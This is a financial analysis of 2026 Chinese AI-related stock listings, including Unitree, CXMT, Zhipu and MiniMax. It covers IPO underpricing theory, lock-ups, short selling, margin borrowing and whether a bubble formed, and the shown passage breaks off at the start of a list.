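Caixin's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026) called Unitree's gain the largest of the year. Caixin published the article at 10:23 a.m., less than an hour into trading, and calculated the gain from the opening price of 1,100 yuan, which was the peak. The shares closed at 845 yuan, according to Dao Insights' *Unitree shares soar 460% on Shanghai debut*. That gain of 460.34 percent was slightly smaller than CXMT's.

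Reports of Unitree's market value differ for the same reason. The company was worth about $66 billion at the opening price and $50.7 billion at the close. Reports of CXMT's first-day gain also differ, because the 531 percent in some headlines was its gain at the midday break, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's July newsletter (2026).

The Standard's *China robot maker Unitree's post-listing slump sparks bubble fears*, a Reuters story, described a loss of about 45 percent since the debut, but that was measured from the opening peak. The fall from the first day's close was about 29 percent.

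### Why Shanghai IPO prices end up so far below the market

Before a STAR Market IPO, institutions tell the company's banks what price they would pay and how many shares they want. The company and its banks discard invalid bids and the highest ones, then use the rest to set a single price. An institution that bids too high gets no shares, while one that bids near the middle pays the same price as everyone else. Bidders therefore have a reason to guess what others will offer and to bid low.

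Because retail investors order only afterward, it was too late to charge more when nearly ten million accounts applied for Unitree's shares.

Reuters reported that the exchanges also guide IPO pricing, which limits how far banks can raise the price when demand is strong. Liimatainen went further and wrote that regulators cap IPO prices. That was close to the truth on the mainland's main boards, where regulators informally held most IPOs to about 23 times yearly profit from 2014 until a reform in 2023. But it fits Unitree badly. Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree to debut on Shanghai market Wednesday* (2026) put the IPO price at 219 times yearly profit, so any cap was far looser. Two weeks earlier, banks had expected the IPO to value Unitree at more than 40 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). The final price valued it at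 61 billion.

CXMT looks much more like a company sold too cheaply. Its IPO price valued it at about 580 billion yuan, only five or six times its yearly profit at the pace it expected for the first half of 2026. Memory chip profits rise and fall sharply, and cautious bidders may have doubted that the boom would last. Even so, the price implied a very steep fall in profit.

Dong Baozhen, who chairs the asset manager Lingtong Shengtai, told Reuters that when the gap between the IPO price and the first-day price is as wide as Unitree's, "either one of them must be wrong." He thought the first-day price was the wrong one. For CXMT, the IPO price seems more likely to be wrong.

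#### Price limits and scarce shares

STAR Market shares normally cannot rise or fall by more than 20 percent in a day, but the exchange suspends the limit for a new stock's first five trading days. If the limit had applied from the start, Unitree would have needed ten days of maximum rises to reach its first-day close. The suspension lets a stock rise in one day from its IPO price to what people will pay, though it doesn't cause the gap between the two.

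People who lost the lottery are the obvious buyers when trading starts. They have already passed the STAR Market's wealth and experience test, and many still want the shares. They also have few alternatives, since only 21 companies listed in Shanghai in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 104 in Hong Kong. Foreign investors have limited access (Chan, 2026, *China’s AI-fueled IPO boom hits $54 billion this year*), so the price depends mostly on what mainland investors think.

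### Explanations from finance research

Economists call a low IPO price underpricing, and they have several theories of why companies accept it.

One explanation for first-day jumps is that strong companies underprice their shares on purpose. In *Signalling by Underpricing in the IPO Market* (1989), Franklin Allen and Gerald Faulhaber argued that a good company can afford to sell its first shares cheaply because investors will pay more for later ones after seeing its results. A weak company could not expect to recover the money, so a low price is a credible sign of quality. This strategy might suit a lab that plans to keep raising money. But Zhipu gained only 13 percent on its first day and still sold seven times as much stock in July as in its IPO, so a large jump is not necessary for raising more later.

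Kevin Rock's *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986) assumes that some investors know more than others. Suppose two companies each sell shares at 10 yuan. One will trade at 12 yuan and the other at 8, and only well-informed investors know which is which. They order only the better company's shares and get most of them. A less informed investor who orders both might receive one good share and four bad ones, making 2 yuan on the good share and losing a total of 8 on the bad ones.

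Outsiders who kept losing money would stop applying. If companies need them, the IPO price has to fall until they break even, which in this example happens at 8.80 yuan:

(12 − 8.80) + 4 × (8 − 8.80) = 0

The two companies' average first-day gain would then be about 14 percent, but outsiders would earn nothing from it because they mostly receive the shares that fall.

Rock's theory could explain a gain like Zhipu's, or Hong Kong's average of 23 percent, but it can't explain Shanghai's gains. Under the theory, outsiders mainly win shares in bad companies, so a high allotment rate should be a warning. CXMT had the highest retail allotment rate on the mainland in 2026, but its shares still rose more than fivefold.

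#### Studies of Chinese IPOs

*Underpricing and Long-Term Performance of IPOs in China* (2004), by Kalok Chan, Junbo Wang and K.C. John Wei, covers 570 A-share and 39 B-share IPOs from 1993 to 1998. B-shares were a class of mainland shares that only foreigners could buy at the time. A-shares gained an average of 178 percent on their first day, and B-shares gained 11.6 percent. First-day gains within the same country therefore varied greatly depending on who could buy the shares and how the price was set. The B-share sample is small, but the gap is very large, and it resembles the one between Shanghai and Hong Kong today.

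In *Regulatory Underpricing* (2011), Lihui Tian found an average gain of 247 percent in more than 1,000 mainland IPOs from the 1990s and early 2000s. Tian attributed the gain mainly to official control of IPO prices and the number of new shares.

Other researchers attribute more of the jump to buyers overpaying. ShunLin Song, JinSong Tan and Yang Yi (2014), in *IPO Initial Returns in China*, examined 948 IPOs from 2006 to 2011, which gained an average of 66 percent on their first day. Using estimates of what each company was worth, they attributed 14 to 22 percentage points of the gain to IPO prices that were too low and 44 to 53 points to first-day prices that were too high. This split is only as reliable as the estimates, which are hardest to make for young companies with little profit.

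All three studies cover years before the STAR Market opened in 2019, so they aren't direct evidence about CXMT or Unitree. They do show that price jumps of several hundred percent have been a feature of mainland IPOs since long before the excitement about AI.

### What a lottery application is worth

An applicant who plans to sell on the first day can estimate the value of applying in advance:

expected profit = chance that a lot wins × profit per lot × number of lots

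A lot of 500 Unitree shares cost 75,400 yuan and was worth 422,500 at the first-day close, a profit of 347,100 yuan (about $51,000). The chance that a lot won was 0.0181 percent, and nobody could apply for more than 12:

0.000181 × 347,100 yuan × 12 ≈ 754 yuan

The best possible application was therefore worth about $111 on average, although nearly every applicant received nothing and a few made a fortune. For CXMT, the profit per lot was only 20,170 yuan, but the average account applied for 173 lots and each had a 0.471 percent chance:

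0.00471 × 20,170 yuan × 173 ≈ 16,400 yuan

That is about $2,400, or more than 20 times the value of a full application for Unitree.

Nobody knew the first-day gains when they applied. But applying could make sense even for someone who thought Unitree badly overpriced. Suppose an applicant believed the shares were worth half the IPO price, and that they would either fall straight to that level or jump by 460 percent. A fall would cost 37,700 yuan per winning lot. The application would still have a positive expected value if the applicant saw more than about a 10 percent chance of the jump:

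0.10 × 347,100 − 0.90 × 37,700 ≈ 780 yuan per winning lot

STAR Market IPOs gained an average of 467 percent that year, so 10 percent was a very low bar. For an applicant who sells immediately, the profit depends on what other people will pay. Some applicants who won Unitree shares said they planned to sell at once. An investor in Chengdu told 重庆商报 that the profit would pay for a Xiaomi car in full. Another, who had won about five times in more than ten years of applying, planned to sell all but 100 shares.

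Applying is free only for people who would have owned Shanghai shares anyway. A full Unitree application required holding 60,000 yuan of Shanghai shares. The exchange's main index fell 6.4 percent in July, so a 60,000-yuan portfolio that tracked the index would have lost about 3,800 yuan, five times what the application was worth.

### What happened to people who bought on the first day

Ma (2026), in *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week*, reported that Unitree closed at 591.53 yuan on August 26, a week after it listed. Someone who had bought 500 shares at the opening price of 1,100 yuan had paid 550,000 yuan (about $81,000) for them:

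500 × (1,100 − 591.53) ≈ 254,000 yuan lost, or 46 percent

A lottery winner who sold at the same opening price had made 474,600 yuan.

Unitree's shares kept falling until October 15, when they touched 404.03 yuan. They then nearly doubled in 18 trading days, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026), which also gives the October low. By the end of November they were at 798.70 yuan, according to *Yushu Technology Co, Ltd (688836)* (2026), an Investing.com market data page that uses Unitree's legal name.

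| Price paid per share | August 26 (591.53 yuan) | October 15 low (404.03 yuan) | End of November (798.70 yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150.80 yuan, in the IPO | +292% | +168% | +430% |
| 845 yuan, at the first-day close | −30% | −52% | −5% |
| 1,100 yuan, at the opening | −46% | −63% | −27% |

Investors who bought at the close and sold in October lost half their money, but those who held until the end of November had almost recovered. Even at its lowest, the price was well over twice what IPO buyers had paid.

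The rebound owed little to Unitree's results. Its third-quarter revenue, published on October 29, missed analysts' forecasts, and its profit for the first nine months fell 18.8 percent, excluding one-off items. Gasgoo attributed the recovery to a rally in robot stocks and to a paper by Apple researchers who had tested their software on a Unitree robot. Analysts' target prices were no steadier than the share price. JPMorgan set a target of 300 yuan in late September and raised it to 995 four weeks later. At the end of November its target was 1,060, while Goldman Sachs's was 347.

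CXMT's first-day buyers did better, at least at first. The shares reached 60 yuan on July 31, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant CXMT’s market capitalization briefly surpasses 4 trillion yuan* (2026). They closed that day about 10 percent above their first-day close.

#### Who sold to them

Investors traded 23.16 billion yuan of Unitree shares on the first day, or 85 percent of the shares available to trade, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026). Mainland rules do not let people sell shares on the day they buy them, so each share could change hands only once, and the sellers must all have been investors who received shares in the IPO. By the close, they had sold most of the shares they were free to sell. If the average sale price was between the opening and closing prices, they had paid around 3 to 4 billion yuan for those shares and made a profit of around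 19 to 20 billion.

Abraham Zhang, chairman of the venture capital firm China Europe Capital, told Reuters that some people had wanted to pump up the shares and dump them at high prices. The heavy selling is consistent with that, but honest investors would also sell after a fivefold gain, so it is weak evidence of manipulation.

Retail investors received about 24 percent of Unitree's offering. At the first-day close, IPO buyers had a combined paper gain of 28 billion yuan. About 6.7 billion of that went to retail investors and the rest to institutions and strategic investors, including DeepSeek. DeepSeek had bought 933,400 shares for 141 million yuan and had a paper gain of almost 650 million yuan (about $95 million), though it had agreed not to sell for three years. Its founder's hedge fund business also received more shares than any other private fund manager.

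Small investors received about half of the shares in CXMT's offering, including the over-allotment, and had gained about 155 billion yuan by the close. That gain was spread over millions of accounts and was 23 times that of the retail investors who were allotted Unitree shares.

### What the companies gave up

A company that sells shares for less than the market will pay raises less money than it could have. Economists call the difference money left on the table:

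money left on the table = shares sold × (first-day close − IPO price)

For Unitree, this comes to 40.45 million × 694.20 yuan, or about 28 billion yuan, more than four times the 6.1 billion it raised. CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan, including the over-allotment, from shares that were worth 377 billion at the first-day close. The difference of about 310 billion yuan ($46 billion) is more than ten times what CXMT originally planned to raise.

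These figures are upper limits, because buyers who paid 49 yuan for some CXMT shares on a frantic first day would not necessarily have paid 377 billion yuan for all the shares in the IPO. But even doubling the IPO price could have raised another 66.6 billion yuan for CXMT, and IPO buyers would still have made 183 percent by the close.

The existing owners bear the loss, because they sell more of the company than necessary. Unitree sold 10 percent for 6.1 billion yuan. At the first-day closing price, about 2 percent would have raised the same sum. Founders may not complain much, because the shares they keep are worth five times as much on paper as at the offer price.

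An AI lab that needs cash for computers has more reason to care about a first-day jump. Suppose DeepSeek sold $5 billion of shares in Shanghai and they rose 467 percent, the STAR Market's average. It would forgo about $23 billion, slightly more than it reportedly raised in its two private rounds combined. If Moonshot sold the same amount in Hong Kong and its shares rose 13 percent, as Zhipu's did, it would forgo $650 million.

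## Free float, short selling and lock-ups: the shares of Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu's first day of trading in Hong Kong was dull, but within six months its shares had reached almost 26 times their IPO price. By late November they had fallen nearly 90 percent from that peak. MiniMax's shares peaked at eight times their IPO price in March, and by late November they traded about 40 percent below the IPO price.

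So few Zhipu and MiniMax shares could be traded that a small number of enthusiastic buyers could set the price, which probably made the rise much bigger. This scarcity is a common explanation for the rise, but it can't explain when the shares rose or fell. News about AI models explains the timing better.

### How little could trade

A company's free float is the part of its shares that investors can trade. After an IPO it can be very small, because lock-ups stop many holders from selling. At Zhipu and MiniMax, cornerstone investors had to wait six months to sell, and executives had to wait a year.

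In May, HSBC analysts put the free float at 4 percent of Zhipu's shares and 5 percent of MiniMax's, according to Yu and Vishnoi's Bloomberg article *China’s hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July*. Zhipu's cornerstone investors held another 6 percent, and employees and other holders subject to the longer lock-up held 40 percent. The remaining half is probably Zhipu's unlisted shares, which cannot trade on the exchange. Zhipu's monthly filing *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026) lists 224.5 million unlisted shares, and the company had about 446 million shares in total in June.

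Other estimates of Zhipu's float are close to HSBC's or lower. *From scarcity to execution*, by The Bamboo Works, counted 11.74 million tradable shares, or 2.6 percent. In *智谱冲击3000港元大关 大模型第一股跻身万亿港元市值俱乐部*, 曾 (2026) calculated that the release of 25.68 million shares in July would increase the float by 148 percent, which implies a float of about 17.4 million shares, or 3.9 percent, before the release. The difference between the two counts is roughly 15 percent of the IPO, the usual size of an over-allotment, so the higher count may include extra shares that the banks sold.

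Zhipu closed at HK$2,410 on June 22, which made the company worth HK$1.07 trillion, according to 中金在线's *盘中最高超2400%年内涨幅，智谱万亿市值是如何炼成的？* (2026). At that price, the 17.4 million tradable shares were worth about HK$42 billion. The rest of the HK$1.07 trillion was the value of the other 96 percent of shares, which nobody could sell on the exchange that day.

With so few shares available, modest sums can move the price. Mainland investors gained access to Zhipu through Stock Connect on June 8, and by June 18 they had bought over HK$5 billion more of its shares than they had sold, as 曾 reported. That sum was less than 1 percent of the company's market value on June 18, but enough to buy roughly 15 to 25 percent of the float.

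Both shares were also unusually volatile. In March, the gap between the day's highest and lowest price averaged 14 percentage points for MiniMax and 13 for Zhipu, compared with 3.6 for Alibaba, according to The Star's *China’s new AI stocks drive volatility in Asia* (2026). Institutions that have to disclose their holdings owned 9.3 percent of MiniMax and about half of Alibaba. The rest of MiniMax includes shares held by founders, staff and funds too small to report, as well as by small investors.

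### Why pessimists could not push the price down

An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short by borrowing it, selling it, and later buying one back to return to the lender. Someone who borrows 100 shares and sells them at HK$1,000 each receives HK$100,000. If the price drops to HK$600, buying them back costs HK$60,000 and leaves a profit of HK$40,000 before fees. But if the price climbs to HK$3,000, the short seller loses HK$200,000, twice the value of the original sale.

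Lenders charge short sellers a fee to borrow shares, and it rises when few shares are available. According to data Yu and Vishnoi obtained from S3 Partners, a data provider, borrowing MiniMax shares cost about 39 percent of their value a year and borrowing Zhipu shares about 27 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for an ordinary, heavily traded stock. To cover the fee on a position held for six months, a short seller would therefore need the price to fall by about 13 percent for Zhipu and nearly 20 percent for MiniMax.

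The economist Edward Miller explained in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) why this matters for prices. Suppose ten investors each want at most one share of a company. The most pessimistic thinks a share is worth HK$10, the next HK$20, and so on up to HK$100.

- If two shares are for sale, the two most optimistic investors get them, and the price can be as high as HK$90.
- If five are for sale, the price has to fall to HK$60 to find five buyers, though nobody has changed their mind.
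- If two are for sale but anyone can borrow and sell another, the price falls to about HK$50. Six investors buy at that price, and the four who think it too high sell borrowed shares, which makes six shares with the original two.

Investors in this example value the share at HK$55 on average. Short selling brings the price close to that average, while a small float and no short selling push the price far above it. The gap is bigger when investors disagree more, and they had plenty to disagree about with Zhipu and MiniMax, which were both young and losing money.

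The conditions in Hong Kong fitted Miller's argument well. Investors also had no options or futures on either stock. Since late April, banks had issued at least 26 call warrants on each, which pay off if the shares rise, but hardly any put warrants, which pay off if they fall. The calls may have added to the buying pressure, because banks that sell them often buy the shares to hedge.

Some pessimists were still able to short the shares. S&P Global's data put short positions at less than 4 percent of each company's total shares. Because the float was only 4 or 5 percent, short sellers may already have borrowed a large part of the shares available to them. Borrowing fees of 39 percent a year also suggest that demand to borrow was high.

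Price risk probably deterred short sellers more than the fee did. Zhipu traded at around HK$1,100 in mid-May. Someone who shorted it at that price would have made about 70 percent before fees by November 20, but would have been down about 170 percent on June 22. Few brokers would let a client keep the position open through such a loss without more collateral.

Miller's argument cannot by itself explain the rise in Zhipu's share price, because the float was about the same on January 8, when the shares closed at HK$131.50, as on June 22, when they touched HK$2,980. Something had to make the optimists much more optimistic between those dates, and the small float then let their opinion set the price.

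### The two shares from January to November

| Date in 2026 | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) |
|---|---|---|
| IPO price, January | 116.20 | 165 |
| First-day close, January 8 and 9 | 131.50 | 345 |
| March high | – | 1,330 |
| May 29 | 1,993 (high) | About 841 (close) |
| June 12, close | 1,097 | 396 |
| June 22 | 2,980 (high), 2,410 (close) | – |
| July 7, close | 1,610 | – |
| July 9, during trading | – | 290 |
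| October 22, low | 447 | 159.10 |
| November 20 and 23, during trading | 323.60 | 97.40 |

Zhipu's shares rose most on days of good news. On February 12, the company released its GLM-5 model and raised its prices for model access by at least 30 percent, and the shares gained almost 43 percent. They reached HK$1,993 on May 29, which some articles still give as the peak, but then fell 45 percent in two weeks. On June 15, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, they rose 32 percent. According to *智谱成为港股历史上首只突破2000港元的个股* (2026), a Shanghai Securities News report carried by 东方财富网, they closed at HK$2,094 three days later, making Zhipu the first Hong Kong stock ever to pass HK$2,000. They reached their record of HK$2,980 on the next trading day.

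MiniMax peaked much earlier, in March. Its shares dropped sharply in June when it halved the price of its main model, M3.

At November prices, Zhipu's shares had gained about 146 percent from their first-day close, despite the less exciting debut, while MiniMax's had lost 72 percent from theirs.

#### Joining the index

Shares of both companies fell around the time they joined the Hang Seng Tech Index on June 8, even though index funds had to buy them at any price and the float was tiny. Zhipu fell from HK$1,300 at midday on June 5 to a low of HK$1,061 on June 11, and MiniMax from HK$575 to a close of HK$396 on June 12.

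Index compilers announce changes in advance, so other investors can buy early and sell to index funds later. The May peak fits that pattern, but it also fits several other explanations, and the index entry seems to explain only a small part of it.

### The July lock-up expiry as a test

The six-month lock-ups ended on July 8 for Zhipu and July 9 for MiniMax, which provided a natural test of the scarcity explanation. Far more shares could be traded, and short sellers would have more to borrow. If scarcity was holding prices up, prices should have fallen.

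Zhipu's shares rose 13 percent after the lock-up ended, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026). The newly tradable shares were worth HK$41.3 billion at the previous day's close of HK$1,610, but most of the cornerstone investors had promised to keep theirs. MiniMax's shares fell 20 percent, to HK$290, on the first day after its lock-up, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX-W解禁首日跌20%* (2026).

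#### How many MiniMax shares came free

Reports of how many MiniMax shares were released from lock-up varied widely. The Standard's *Chinese AI startups Zhipu MiniMax face pressure as 50b lock ups expire* counted 16.5 million cornerstone shares, about 5 percent of the company. 鞭牛士's *智谱和MiniMax大跌超8%* (2026) counted more than 100 million shares, or 34 percent. HSBC had put the holdings of cornerstone investors and employees at 65 percent, although MiniMax's executives could not sell until January.

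The Standard seems to have left out shares held by employees and other early holders. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, valued the shares about to reach the market at $11.5 billion. If that figure covers only these two companies, it supports a larger count, because Zhipu's release and MiniMax's cornerstone shares were together worth about $6.6 billion.

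If the 34 percent figure is right, MiniMax's float grew roughly eightfold, while Zhipu's grew two and a half times on paper and by less in practice because of the promises. MiniMax had both the larger release and the larger fall, which is consistent with Miller's argument. This gives some support to the scarcity explanation, but two companies are a very small sample.

#### Had investors already priced it in?

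Investors knew the July lock-up expiry dates months ahead and could have sold early. Both stocks fell by about half in the two weeks to June 12, and Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) linked the slide to the approaching expiry. On this view, Zhipu's shares rose in July because investors were relieved that the selling they had feared did not happen.

Fear of the lock-up expiry fits the price of MiniMax, whose shares fell before the expiry and again when it came. It is a poor fit for Zhipu, whose shares nearly tripled in the ten days after June 12. Investors who feared the July 8 expiry in mid-June should have been more afraid a week later, with the date closer and the price far higher. Zhipu then fell by a third between the June 22 close and July 7, and fear of the expiry may explain some of that drop. But the explanation can't be tested if every fall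 is attributed to the lock-up and every rise to excitement about a model.

The June slide had other possible causes. Both labs had just announced plans for second listings in Shanghai, SpaceX was about to go public and draw money away, and the Hang Seng Tech Index had lost 8.4 percent in a month. The Bamboo Works doubted that the lock-ups were the only cause.

#### New shares on top

Zhipu's sale of new shares right after the lock-up expired is harder to reconcile with scarcity than the 13 percent rise. Cao (2026) reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* that Zhipu set out on July 9 to raise HK$31.4 billion. The sale increased its share count by about 4 percent, roughly as many shares as investors had been able to trade before July. The price still rose, and on July 14 Semafor reported that Zhipu was rising while other technology shares in Hong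 Kong and on the mainland fell.

Demand for Zhipu's shares was evidently strong enough that week to absorb a much larger supply. MiniMax sold new shares the same month at HK$268, below its July 9 price, so expectations of that sale may have contributed to the fall in its share price.

The cornerstone investors' promises can't fully explain Zhipu's rise either. Manycore, a Hangzhou company that makes 3D design software, had a much bigger lock-up expiry on October 19, when holders of 93 percent of its shares became free to sell. Its managers promised the next day not to sell for 12 months, but the shares still lost more than half their value that month, according to 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026). Manycore was already trading below its IPO price and its revenue had barely grown, so its investors had less reason to hold on. Zhipu's cornerstone investors held shares worth nearly fourteen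 times what they had paid and had just seen the company release a successful new model.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, eight days after Zhipu's lock-up ended. The next day, Zhipu's shares fell by almost 30 percent. No Zhipu shares were released from lock-up that day. Investors had learned that a rival's model was better than they expected, and they lowered their estimates of what Zhipu could earn.

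The sell-off spread beyond Zhipu. Gordon reported that the chipmaker TSMC, which had just announced a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit, fell 7 percent the same day, and that SoftBank, which investors treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9 percent. By early afternoon in New York, Nvidia was down 1.2 percent and the Nasdaq 100 was down 1 percent. Chip stocks were already falling before K3, so the model doesn't explain all of these declines. But Zhipu's percentage fall was at least three times as large as any of the others, which makes sense because K3 threatened its product most directly.

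A larger float may have made the fall worse. A week or so earlier, short sellers would have struggled to borrow Zhipu shares, and the cornerstone investors could not have sold theirs. By July 17 both groups could act on bad news. The timing makes it impossible to fully separate the effect of the larger float from that of the news itself, but Zhipu's shares would probably have fallen sharply with any float, because its main model had just lost its lead.

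### The long slide after July

Zhipu's shares dropped below HK$1,000 on August 18, according to 新浪网's *港股AI大模型股解禁后为何集体跳水？* (2026), and MiniMax's fell below their IPO price on October 22. 每经网's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026) puts Zhipu's price at HK$323.60 on November 20, still almost three times its IPO price. MiniMax set a new low on November 23 and was trading at HK$97.40 that morning, according to 东方财富网's *MINIMAX-W(00100)早盘跌超7%* (2026).

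A slow decline after the lock-ups fits Miller's argument, since more holders sell and short selling gets easier, but the business news could also explain it. 凤凰网's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) blamed MiniMax's fall on high costs, cheap new models from Chinese rivals, price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a new model on October 19 that failed to impress investors. Hong Kong technology shares were also falling, and the Hang Seng Tech Index lost more than 4 percent on the morning MiniMax fell below its IPO price.

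Borrowing fees would help separate these causes. If they dropped from 27 and 39 percent toward the normal 0.25 percent after July while the shares fell, that would be good evidence that pessimists had previously been kept from shorting the shares. If the fees stayed high, more of the decline would have to be due to the business news.

The shares of both companies still swing sharply despite the bigger float. Both rose by more than 20 percent at one point on November 27. 证券时报 reported that Zhipu was down more than 10 percent on the morning of December 2, then up more than 12 percent on the morning of December 4. Headlines focus on the most volatile days, so they can't show whether the average swing has shrunk since March. But such swings suggest that investors still disagree widely about what the labs are worth.

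### The larger release in January 2027

Zhipu's founding team and early backers, including Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Ant, can sell their shares from January 8, 2027, a year after the IPO. Hu's *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong* (2026) put the release at up to 40 percent of the company, and HSBC also estimated 40 percent. Forty percent of June's share count is about 178 million shares, nearly seven times as many as were released in July, and would be worth around HK$58 billion at the November 20 price.

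Zhipu had 263.1 million H-shares at the end of November. If 178 million of them are still under lock-up, investors can trade about 85 million, or 17 percent of the company. Releasing the locked-up shares would roughly triple the number available to trade. MiniMax's executives can also start selling in January.

The early backers have a stronger reason to sell than the cornerstone investors had in July. They have waited longer, many presumably paid far less than the IPO price, and the shares have lost most of their value since June. Some may promise to hold, as the cornerstone investors did, and a founder who sold heavily would alarm other investors. Short sellers should also find it easier to bet against Zhipu in advance this time, because more shares are available to borrow. If they bet against it early, much of the fall may come before January 8, and the price could move little on the day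 itself.

Zhipu may also have to issue more shares. According to its November filing, it owes 20.14 billion yuan (about HK$23.5 billion) on convertible bonds due in 2027, which holders can exchange for shares at HK$892.50 each. If all of them did, Zhipu would issue 26.4 million shares and owe nothing. But with the shares near HK$324, holders would do better to take the cash. Zhipu could pay them from the money it raised in July, if it has not spent too much of that on computing. If it had to sell new shares at the November price instead, it would need to issue about 73 million, increasing its share count by 15 percent.

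## Was it a frenzy, and was it a bubble?

Zhipu's shares lost nearly 90% of their value between June and November, and many other Chinese AI shares also fell heavily. In July, CNA had reported a "retail frenzy" around Chinese AI companies. By October 27, Reuters was explaining a crash, in an analysis that The Straits Times published as *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026).

A frenzy is a rush to buy in which people pay little attention to what the shares are worth. In a bubble, the price climbs far above any reasonable estimate of what the company will earn for its owners, and buyers accept it because they expect to sell for more. News reports often run three claims together:

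1. Many people wanted the shares.
2. They bought without regard to value.
3. Prices stood far above any defensible value.

Counts of accounts and orders can show that many people wanted shares. Showing that buyers ignored value requires evidence of how they decided, such as a survey asking what they thought the companies would earn. Showing that prices were too high requires an estimate of the profits that would justify them, and good reasons to think the companies won't earn that much.

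A buying frenzy can happen without a bubble, and the reverse is also possible. More than nine million accounts applied for CXMT's shares, but the IPO price valued the company at only five or six times its yearly profit, so applicants were seeking shares that looked cheap. Zhipu's shares could reach almost 26 times their IPO price without a crowd of buyers because so few of them could trade.

### What small investors knew and wanted

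The lotteries for CXMT and Unitree shares leave little doubt that millions of people wanted to buy them. But applying was free and winners usually made money, so the lotteries are poor evidence of how carefully people judged the companies.

Interviews give more direct evidence of people's reasons. Chen Wensheng, who owns a small business in the southern province of Hainan, told Reuters that buying felt safer because of apparent official support for companies like Unitree, whose investors included state-backed funds. By October Chen and friends had losses. Among the CXMT applicants, Luo Yi relied on an account manager's view of the odds, and Kevin Chen on the usual rise in new mainland shares. None of these reasons depends on what the company earns. But these are only three people, chosen by reporters, so the interviews cannot show how common such reasoning is among millions of investors.

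Small investors also learn from one another. In Shanghai, some still meet at street-side "stock salons" to swap tips and argue about shares. CNA's July article included a picture of one. A salon is a good place to hear which shares are popular, though it attracts people who already like talking about the market.

Many savers also had few good alternatives to shares. China's housing market, where families had long put much of their savings, began to slump in 2021. The big state banks cut their one-year deposit rate to 0.95 percent in May 2025, and currency controls make it hard to invest abroad. At that rate, a deposit of 105 yuan earns about 1 yuan a year, which is also the annual profit behind 105 yuan of shares priced at 105 times earnings. This makes the high share prices easier to understand, but shares are riskier than deposits because they can lose 40 percent of their value in four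 months.

### Borrowing peaked before the July headlines

Buying shares with borrowed money is better evidence of conviction than a free lottery entry, because the borrower can lose money. In margin trading, a broker lends a client money to buy shares and holds the client's shares and cash as security. Suppose an investor with 1 million yuan borrows another million and buys 2 million yuan of shares. If the shares fall 30 percent, they are worth 1.4 million, and the investor has lost 600,000 of the original million. The account is now worth 140 percent of the debt. Brokers usually sell the shares at around that level unless the client adds security.

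王 (2026) traced these loans through the first half of the year in *复盘2026年上半年两融市场*. Yicai Global's *China’s Margin Trading, Securities Lending Balance Drops Over USD93 Billion* (2026) gives the peak and the decline. The totals include a small amount of shares lent to short sellers.

| Date in 2026 | Margin balance |
|---|---|
| Start of January | 2.54 trillion yuan |
| End of February | 2.67 trillion yuan |
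| End of April | 2.72 trillion yuan |
| June 25 | 3.03 trillion yuan |
| October 27 | 2.41 trillion yuan |

The balance fell by more than 400 billion yuan (about $60 billion) in July, its largest monthly drop of the year, so investors were repaying loans in the same month that nearly ten million accounts applied for CXMT's shares. Investors who borrowed to buy shares had rushed in during May and June, and that rush was over by the time the press reported a frenzy.

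Account openings also rose, but the monthly figures don't suggest a sudden rush in midsummer. Investors opened 960,600 margin accounts in the first half, 57 percent more than a year earlier, according to 千龙网's *增超76%！两融新开户，最新数据出炉* (2026). The busiest month was January, with 190,500, while June had 179,000. These figures leave out ordinary share accounts, which most beginners would open first. The 16.5 million margin accounts at the end of June had an average of about 180,000 yuan (some $27,000) outstanding. Many probably had no loan, so the typical borrower owed more.

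The borrowers concentrated on AI hardware. In the first half, they put a net 269.7 billion yuan into electronics shares and 71 billion into communications shares, 王 reported. Their favorite was Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centers and whose shares rose more than 80 percent in those six months. They reduced their loans on car, property and farming shares. Favoring AI hardware could have been sensible if they expected the industry's profits to jump, but the totals don't show whether they considered how much of that growth was already reflected in share prices.

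### How 2026 compares with 2015

Mainland China's best-known recent stock bubble peaked in June 2015. The Shanghai Composite Index, which covers the whole Shanghai exchange, then lost more than 40 percent in about eleven weeks. Borrowing had grown much larger relative to the market than it did in 2026:

| | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin balance as a share of tradable market value | 4.27% on June 18 | 2.85% on June 30 |
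| Margin trades as a share of all trading | More than 22% at the highest | About 10% in June |
| Security required for a new loan of 1 million yuan | 500,000 yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Fall in the Shanghai Composite | More than 40% in about eleven weeks | 13.7% from the end of June to late November |

The official figures understate the difference, because many investors in 2015 also borrowed from lenders outside the regulated brokerages. 金融界's *A股，新纪录！两融余额首次突破3万亿元* (2026) put total borrowing in 2015 at nearly 20 percent of the value of freely traded shares. On June 24 it concluded that the market was much less of a bubble than its record borrowing might suggest. A week later technology shares began a fall that roughly halved their indices by late November. Moderate borrowing may have kept the damage from spreading to the whole market, but it did not protect people who owned AI shares.

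Retail rushes into shares are fairly common in China, which makes 2026 look less unusual. When the STAR Market opened in 2019, its first four IPOs drew retail orders for up to 2,500 times the shares available, as Rebecca Feng wrote in *Rising Star*. In July 2020, 2.4 million people started investing in mainland shares, the most in any month since June 2015, according to The Star's *Millions of Chinese investors rushed into July's stock market rally* (2020). A large number of retail buyers is weak evidence that prices are about to crash.

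### The argument that it was a bubble

The case for a bubble in Chinese AI shares has four steps:

1. Prices implied profits that the companies were unlikely to earn.
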